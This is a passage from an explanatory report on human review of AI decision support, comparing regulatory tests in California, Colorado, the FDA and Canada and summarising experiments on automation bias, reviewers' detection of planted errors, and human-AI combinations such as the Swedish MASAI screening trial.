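Having a doctor make the decision is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Software that looks for tumours in a scan fails the first criterion even if a radiologist examines every image afterwards. Software that advises patients directly fails the third. The fourth is the most important for decision support in general, because it concerns whether a person could find out that the advice is wrong.

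Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and shows the kidney test result it used, the date of the test and the passage it applied from the dosing guideline. A doctor who knows that the patient's kidneys have recovered since the test can see why the advice no longer fits. A program that displayed only "reduce dose: 87% confidence" would probably fail the fourth criterion, because the doctor could agree or disagree but would have no basis to review.

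The benefits office could apply the same idea, although no medical device rule covers it. A recommendation such as "Refuse: income 1,450 a month, limit 1,400, see the March payslip" lets an official check the figure and notice that March included a one-off bonus, which a score of 35 alone would not. But the official still has to open the payslip, and showing the basis can't help with evidence the system never found.

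The criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible rather than what doctors do with it. If a hospital gave its doctors so little time that they accepted every dose recommendation, that alone wouldn't necessarily make the program a device. The FDA mostly regulates the manufacturer, which can show doctors the guideline but can't make them read it.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

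In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software outside device regulation to offer a professional options to consider, and it treated a program that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment as a device. Under the more lenient 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the software may still legally be a device, and the agency could change its policy without Congress changing the law.

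Under the old approach, a developer could have a reason to add worse options to the screen so that the program offered a list, even when a patient's allergies and kidney function left only one suitable antibiotic. The extra options don't help the doctor, who might pick one of them.

But a single suggestion also leaves the doctor with less to do. On the ten-level scale of automation, software that offers one option for the doctor to accept ranks higher than software that offers a short list. The developer must also judge that no other option is appropriate, and the software may be wrong about that. If the record omits an allergy, the program might present an unsafe antibiotic as the only reasonable choice. A doctor who can see which allergies the program considered has some chance of noticing the omission, so leniency toward single suggestions makes the fourth criterion more important.

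The 2022 guidance also warned that automation bias gets worse when people must act urgently, because they have too little time to consider other information. It therefore treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. Law firms disagree about how much of this the 2026 revision kept, so developers of emergency software should rely on the guidance itself rather than a summary.

The statute hasn't changed. A doctor who has one minute to decide on treatment for a suspected stroke can't do much independent review, however clearly the software presents its sources. A program designed for such decisions therefore seems unlikely to meet the fourth criterion, whether or not the guidance discusses automation bias. How clinicians perform with AI advice is a separate question, which experiments can answer better than legal definitions can.

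### Canada requires a human for the most serious decisions

The Canadian Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, so a federal department can't avoid it by having an official approve each recommendation. The directive doesn't cover private companies or provincial governments.

Before using a system, the department completes an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system in one of four levels. These range from level I, for decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are brief and reversible, to level IV, for very serious decisions, whose effects may be permanent. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision.

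The directive thus requires human decision-making for high-impact systems and does not exempt systems that have it. A department that adds an official to a level III system must still meet the other requirements, such as testing the system for bias and explaining decisions to the people affected. The directive applies whether or not a score influenced the official, which avoids most of the argument over that question in Colorado.

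The disadvantage is that a department gets less credit for good review. A department that gives its officials ten minutes per file may face much the same paperwork as one that gives them three. Requiring a human to make the final decision at level III or IV could also add errors if the system is very accurate and the human review is poor.

### What each test rewards

An organisation that wants to avoid regulation will naturally build whatever the test recognises:

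| Test | What can keep a system outside | What the organisation has reason to provide |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy rules | A person who understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | An involved person for each decision |
| Colorado's Act and adopted rules | Evidence that the output was at most a minor factor | Records of what reviewers read, how long they had and what authority they held |
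| FDA criteria for decision support | A permitted kind of software whose advice a professional can independently review | Sources and reasons that the professional can check |
| Canada's directive | A reviewer alone can't | Human final decisions where the impact is high |

California's test takes the least effort to meet and is the easiest to meet poorly, because a business can convince itself that its staff analyse the output when they mostly agree with it. Colorado's presumption makes that harder, but a skilled official who keeps no notes may look worse under it than a mediocre one who documents everything. The FDA's fourth criterion improves the advice itself, which mostly helps reviewers who examine it carefully.

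None of these rules sets a minimum share of the system's errors that reviewers must catch, or a maximum rate at which they may wrongly override it. Suppose two contractors in Colorado give their officials the same training, authority and ten minutes per file, and keep equally good logs. In a test, one group of officials catches 60% of the system's errors and the other catches 15%. Both contractors could rebut the presumption with the same evidence, and applicants refused by the second group would be no more likely to receive an explanation than those refused by the first.

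## How often do reviewers catch the system's errors in experiments?

When researchers plant errors in an AI system's advice, people catch from about 20% to more than 90% of them, depending on the task and the reviewer. At the benefits office, that difference would determine whether review is worthwhile. Suppose the system is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases and officials wrongly change 1% of its correct outputs. If they catch 20% of the errors, 495 decisions will still be wrong, almost as many as without review. If they catch 92%, 135 will be wrong.

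### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice, for example by confirming a refusal although the payslips show that the applicant qualifies. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. If a benefits system normally flags conflicting income figures but fails to in one case, an official who has come to rely on the flags may miss the conflict too. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the usual definition of automation bias, which covers both kinds of error. It says that people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

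*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that gave advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such an experiment in detail. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges and position. Half of them had a computer that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the computer could be wrong but the gauges couldn't. When the computer failed to announce an event, they missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the computer. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 65% of the time. Yet they underestimated the computer's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%. They also responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall than students without the computer did (89 against 84), so people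 can show strong automation bias and still do better with the computer than without it.

Experience seems to protect reviewers somewhat against wrong suggestions. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

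### Doctors, teachers and recruiters who get wrong advice

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

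The researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations given to half the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Both groups had sound recommendations on the other three cases, so if they did equally well on those, the drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

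The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation that compared 223 health professionals' accuracy with and without AI advice. Good advice made them much more accurate, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. Something similar may apply to benefits work, since *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot could help caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate.

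People also defer to wrong advice from other people. To find out how much an AI source adds to this deference, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers saw which answers were right and wrong, so they could easily work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and half that it came from an AI system.

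When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. With statistical controls, the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, and both groups ended up further from the fair mark, at 1.8 to 1.9 points. Most of the remaining error therefore had nothing to do with AI. Still, if benefits officials react like these teachers, an AI label would make wrong refusals more likely to stand but have little effect on wrong approvals.

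Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the AI's harsh mark stand partly because they saw a strict system as competent. The evidence for this is weaker because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had marked the exercise, and the teachers on average rated the AI less able than a human colleague.

Recruitment experiments have found more extreme deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates had similar qualifications. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose that person. This left 1,526 hiring scenarios.

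Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI recommendations or with balanced ones. For a high-status job, they chose mostly White candidates about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45% less likely to choose mostly White candidates for a high-status job when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

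These numbers measure how much the AI influenced people, not how many errors they missed. The main candidates were about equally good, so anyone who followed the AI made a defensible individual choice. The discrimination becomes clear only over many choices, and each participant saw just one job with such extreme bias, so even an attentive recruiter might not notice this kind of fault.

Reviewers may also notice a bias and follow the system anyway. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, human resources and banking professionals followed biased advice as often as fair advice, even though they could see on the screen how much gender and nationality had counted for or against each applicant. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the biased AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%). In follow-up interviews and workshops,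 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. For reviewers like these, a clear rule might achieve more than training to spot bias.

### What makes errors hard to catch

The same reviewers may catch most errors of one kind and miss most of another. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, basing the errors on those that real language models make. Participants saw each suggestion next to its source table, with the rules for judging it at the bottom of the screen.

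Participants corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the rules. For one table, the suggestion was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it, because recognising that it was correct required specialist knowledge about electricity emissions. People who lack the necessary knowledge can miss errors and add new ones. A benefits official who doesn't know about the exception for carers could compare every figure with the payslips and still confirm a wrong refusal.

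Rare errors should be harder to catch, because people have less reason to look for them and less practice in recognising them. Most of these experiments can't show how large this effect is, because their systems erred often. Half of the ChatGPT recommendations given to the misled physicians were wrong, as were four of the seven suggestions that counted in the emissions task. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found that this had no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven. But seeing three correct suggestions is very different from seeing months of them, so this is weak evidence about officials who have used an accurate system for a long time.

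The evidence on workload is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, 120 medical students wrote prescriptions with software meant to warn them about mistakes. Without interruptions, they followed false warnings 66% of the time in simple cases and 52% in complex ones. When the researchers interrupted them during simple cases, the rate was 54%, so being busier didn't make them more likely to follow the software.

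*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, finds earlier research inconclusive about how workload and time pressure affect automation bias. Most of that research links the bias to doing several tasks at once, but people also show it when doing a single task, possibly because the output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when checking is harder. If so, giving officials more time may help little when they still can't follow the system's reasons.

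People may accept an AI's recommendation because the explanation sounds good, so adding explanations may not help them catch its errors. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those without, especially when it recommended rejecting a proposal.

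Evaluators who saw written reasons followed the AI's recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than those of people who saw recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the reasons led people to reject unusual ideas with high potential. However, people with either kind of AI made better decisions than people without it, so agreeing with the AI more often wasn't harmful in itself. The explanations seem to have persuaded people to agree more often without helping them judge when to agree.

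Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on human reviewers to AI systems that look for security flaws in software. In the earlier example, the refusal gives the applicant's income, the limit and the relevant payslip, so the official can check the income in a minute. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's "overall financial profile" would take much longer to check, and the official might accept it because it sounds reasonable.

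People may also miss errors because they see the advice before forming their own view and then tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. This probably explains why the Greek teachers' marks were so far from the fair one even when they thought a colleague had given the 5. Anchoring doesn't require much trust in the source, so telling people to distrust AI may not prevent it.

### Judging first and other remedies

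One simple approach is to make people judge the case before they see the AI's advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with 150 lay people in Spain, who decided whether defendants were guilty. They had help from an AI system that gave erroneous assessments. Some had to record their own judgement before seeing the assessment, while others saw the assessment first. Wrong assessments did more harm to people's judgements when they came first. "Cognitive forcing functions" are measures that make people think before they accept advice, and *Trusting the Tool* also includes judging first among those that reduce over-reliance.

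An office saves little time if officials judge each file before they see the system's recommendation. People may also become attached to their first judgement and reject correct advice, which would raise the wrong-override rate. The office could use this procedure for only some files, but it would have to choose them carefully. If it hid the recommendation only when the system proposed a refusal, officials would soon work out that a hidden recommendation meant a refusal.

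Recording a reviewer's judgement before they see the system's output makes automation bias easier to measure. An official who confirms a wrong refusal may have been misled by the system, but might also have reached the same conclusion alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure that distinguishes the two by counting "negative consultations", cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed their mind because of the system's wrong output.

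Another approach is to warn people about particular outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they were shown an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on assessments by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

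This result is promising, but the traffic light may work less well in practice than it did with planted errors. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same mistakes. Real errors might come from misleading details in the case, which could lead all the models to the same wrong diagnosis, and the physicians would then see a green light next to it.

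In a follow-up to the flight experiments, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because people can learn to question an instruction in front of them, but they have nothing to question when the system gives none. Crews of two were as likely as people working alone to make either kind of error. An office therefore can't assume that a second official will catch what the first missed, although two officials who judged the case separately might do better than a pair working together.

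Making people responsible for the result has had mixed effects. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites earlier flight simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. But BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which stressing users' responsibility for the final decision didn't help, while showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. A benefits office might therefore do better to replace a score of 35 with its components than to remind officials that they are in charge.

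In the emissions task, Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it had no meaningful effect. This may be because the sum was small and most people had little chance of winning it. Participants may also have already been doing their best at a task they found hard.

The researchers also made some participants enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions, a finding the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites in its discussion of automation bias. But they also changed fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to mark a suggestion as wrong. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to override suggestions without making them worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. A rule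 that officials must write a justification only when they override could have the same effect, which would help with a very accurate system and do harm with a poor one.

### People who distrust the machine or follow it selectively

Some people resist wrong advice quite well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on identification tasks. On easy tasks, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The difference held after the researchers accounted for people's beliefs about AI, their background in it and how well they had done in practice. Both rates are far lower than those in the flight and prescribing experiments, probably in part because people could often see the right answer for themselves.

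In other experiments, people had some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, but not much. *Transparent systems, opaque results* studied an automated aid that recommended moving left or right. People followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones. Making the aid's workings more transparent had no significant effect on how often they followed the wrong ones.

Since there were only two options, anyone who rejected a correct recommendation got the answer wrong. Participants therefore had a detection rate of about 43% and a wrong-override rate of about 25%. Under the error model, review at those rates would reduce errors only if the aid was wrong more than 36% of the time, and few organisations would want to use such an inaccurate system. Although participants didn't blindly follow the aid, their review would have increased errors overall with any reasonably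 accurate one.

People can also become too distrustful. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on algorithm aversion in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed humans. In their own experiment, people with a negative attitude to AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. The experiment favoured sceptics because more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong. In an office whose system was right 99% of the time, sceptics might do worse than trusting officials.

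Automation bias can account for a large share of the errors people make with AI help, even when it causes few errors overall. BrainFacts describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than 2 in every 100 readings, to automation bias.

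### How far the results apply to professionals at work

The table converts several of these results into the share of wrong advice that people resisted or corrected, which roughly corresponds to *d*.

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they checked | Wrong advice resisted or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students | Instructions in a flight simulator | 35% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Suggested mammogram ratings | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
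| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | Medical students | Warnings about prescriptions | 34% to 48% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | Emissions figures | 31% to 82%, depending on the error |
| *Transparent systems, opaque results* | Experiment participants | Recommended manoeuvres | 43% |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Cadets and the public | Easy identification tasks | 92% and 82% |

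The type of task seems to matter at least as much as whether the reviewers are professionals. Online workers caught most of the swapped digits in a subject they probably knew little about, while inexperienced radiologists missed most of the wrong ratings in their own field. Reading a mammogram is much harder than comparing two numbers, so these results don't make online workers better reviewers. But an office can't tell from its officials' job title what share of errors they will catch.

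In short experiments, unlike in ordinary work, researchers know which outputs are wrong. They can also assign people to conditions at random, so if people who judge a case before seeing the system's output do better, the order is probably the reason. At work, the most careful officials might be the ones who choose to judge first, so comparing them with their colleagues would measure their care as well as the effect of the procedure. The differences between conditions in an experiment probably carry over to professionals better than the detection rates themselves.

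The rates found in experiments could be higher or lower than those in practice. Participants who notice two planted errors in ten minutes may start looking for more, while an official who sees one error a week has little reason to. But participants have less at stake than professionals and often know less. They are also using the system for the first time, whereas an official may have learned over the years that it misreads tax forms from the self-employed.

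In practice, professionals can also gather more evidence. A benefits official can phone the applicant, and a doctor can examine the patient or order another test, but the physicians in Pakistan had only written cases. Some of the Greek teachers said they would normally consider a pupil's illness or family circumstances, which weren't part of the exercise. Goulas and colleagues also point out that their checklist made the right mark unusually easy to find, and that ambiguity and fatigue in real marking could make teachers rely on the AI either more or less.

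*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, partly because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system. But real decisions are also hard to study. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the résumé study, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get because it is sensitive and raises privacy concerns.

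At least one medical trial took place in a working setting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes by doctors whose patients hadn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial didn't measure how many the doctors would have caught.

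## Do people advised by AI decide better than the AI alone?

People advised by AI usually don't decide better than the AI alone, although they tend to decide better than people without AI advice. Both findings come from experiments that compare a person alone, a person with AI advice, and the AI alone on the same task. The benefits office needs all three arrangements, because comparing only officials with and without the system can show whether the system is worth buying, but not whether officials should be able to overrule it. Planting errors in the advice and counting only the ones officials catch won't show that either, because officials also change correct outputs to wrong ones.

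### What happens on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary within a group. On the measures the researchers used, people with AI scored on average 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

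The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. People with AI did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but they did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so this is mostly evidence about decision support.

One team of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, two of which show the contrast well:

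| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Some arithmetic supports this. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 5% of the birds, and someone who always sided with whichever was right would score 95%. Participants got most of the way to that score. The same calculation gives 88% for the hotel reviews, so there were many AI errors to correct, but participants who were barely better than chance at the task couldn't tell which ones they were.

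These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, which could have meant the problem was fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* and found the same pattern again. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers.

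AI agents found and read the papers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the data may be wrong. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so most of the models studied are probably well behind today's. Better models may well make the problem worse, because the AI alone would be strongest on more tasks.

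Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a comparison with the AI alone. If a supplier presents evidence that officials do better with its system, it has probably compared them with officials who didn't have it. That is the right comparison where the law requires a person to decide, but an office that is free to automate also needs a comparison with the system working alone.

Some results are exceptions to the average. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's advice outscored both people without the model and the model alone, beating the better of the two by about 10%. Everyone also had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm, so even the people without the model had some help.

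### Radiologists and doctors

Experts don't always use advice well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five highly experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, even though it never saw the clinical history. But giving radiologists its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average.

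The radiologists' estimates moved noticeably closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. The advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but did harm when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated those estimates as independent evidence even though the AI was reading the same X-ray. If a radiologist and the AI both read a faint shadow as pneumonia, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than a separate test would be. A benefits official makes a similar mistake when they feel reassured because the system read the same income from the same payslip.

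The radiologists could add to what the AI provided. Seeing patients' clinical histories made them more accurate, and a statistical formula that combined their unaided judgements with the AI's estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of them. The experiment's AI used a 2019 algorithm, so radiologists might add less to a current one, especially if hospitals could give it the clinical histories too.

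Trials of language models have found a similar gap. In 2024, Goh and colleagues reported a trial in which 50 US physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Better design may narrow the gap. In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues gave clinicians a chatbot that set out where its diagnosis agreed and disagreed with theirs. Clinicians did clearly better with the chatbot, scoring 85% when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using conventional tools. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it, so there was no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's own performance.

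However, written cases favour the AI because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. At the benefits office, a system that does well on complete files might do much worse when an applicant has left out a document and nobody phones to ask for it.

### Judges who override risk scores

Judges in many US courts see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. It is hard to tell whether overriding the score leads to better decisions, because nobody finds out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang addressed this problem in 2023 with statistical methods that rely on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random.

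In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm advising them when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were more likely than the rest to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

If benefits officials differ this much, a few of them make useful overrides, which the average rate of wrong overrides doesn't show. The office could send disputed files to those officials instead of abolishing overrides. However, it would need many overrides from each official to distinguish skill from luck.

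In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues found that showing the court a risk tool's recommendations didn't significantly improve decisions about cash bail. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than letting a judge decide, whether or not the judge saw them. The tool calculated its scores from only nine facts, such as the defendant's age and past convictions, so a judge who had read the file could know a lot that the scores didn't include.

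### Letting the system decide the clear cases

The office could let the system decide the clear applications and give the rest to officials, with or without its recommendation, but deciding which applications are clear is difficult.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method and tested it on fact-checking. Members of the US public judged whether statements were true, with GPT-4o's estimates of how likely each statement was to be true. The researchers first calibrated the estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true.

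Call the estimate *x*. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees the estimate gets the answer right. The person should therefore decide only when:

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone | Person who sees the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% correct | 73% correct |
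| 50% | 50% correct | 62% correct |
| 57% | 57% correct | 64% correct |
| 81% | 81% correct | 79% correct |

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI here, because they could always copy its answer. These participants did worse on the clear cases because they were too confident in their own judgement. When they called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was completely uncertain, but this reduced their accuracy only modestly.

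The best policy was to let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

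Once the AI had handled the clear cases, showing people its estimates for the rest made no significant difference. An estimate near 50% contains little information, so people gain little from seeing it. Withholding it also prevents them from following it uncritically.

The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, with internet access. Alone, it was right on 86.4% of the statements. Restricting it to decision support, with people making every decision, would lower accuracy to an estimated 83.0%, or about a quarter more errors. The best division of cases, with people deciding about 14% of them, would reach an estimated 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points better than the model alone.

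This is a projection from how people responded to estimates in 2024, before the newer model existed. It also concerns lay people checking facts, who lack a benefits official's training and power to phone the applicant. But it may understate how good the model is. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's supposed errors by hand, they found the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

Suppose the benefits office's system again makes 500 errors in 10,000 applications. Its confidence is high for 8,000 of them, and it gets 1% of those wrong, which is 80 errors. The other 420 errors are among the 2,000 doubtful applications. If officials decide the doubtful applications without a recommendation and get 10% wrong, the total is 280 errors. That is slightly fewer than the 295 in the first example, and officials read only a fifth of the applications instead of all of them. But if the doubtful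 applications are so hard that officials get 25% wrong, the total is 580, which is more than the 500 errors from automating everything.

The division also fails if the system is confident for bad reasons. A forged payslip may look clear to the system, and then no official would see it. More generally, *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that no fixed rule for combining two parties' calibrated predictions can guarantee a result at least as accurate as the less accurate party's, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. The other party can step in only for obvious cases, and high confidence isn't enough to make a case obvious. An office can still do well with confidence thresholds, but it has to test them on its own applications.

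### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence for sorting cases by risk comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported breast screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans had a single reader.

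The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. MASAI therefore used AI both to decide how much human attention each scan got and to advise the radiologists, but no woman got a result from the software alone.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening, and which are a good measure of what screening misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval is below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance for judging AI-supported screening no worse than ordinary screening.

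Headlines about a 12% reduction in interval cancers overstate the result, since the difference was 82 cases against 93, which could easily be chance. The evidence that AI support saves work is firmer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false alarms.

The AI group also had higher sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Most of this improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, not from the small drop in interval cancers. Some of these extra cancers might have become dangerous later and others might never have caused harm, but two years is too short to tell.

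MASAI had no group in which AI read the scans alone, but another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. AI therefore seems able to replace the second radiologist fairly easily and may be able to replace the first, although one trial of cancer detection is weak evidence for removing every human reader.

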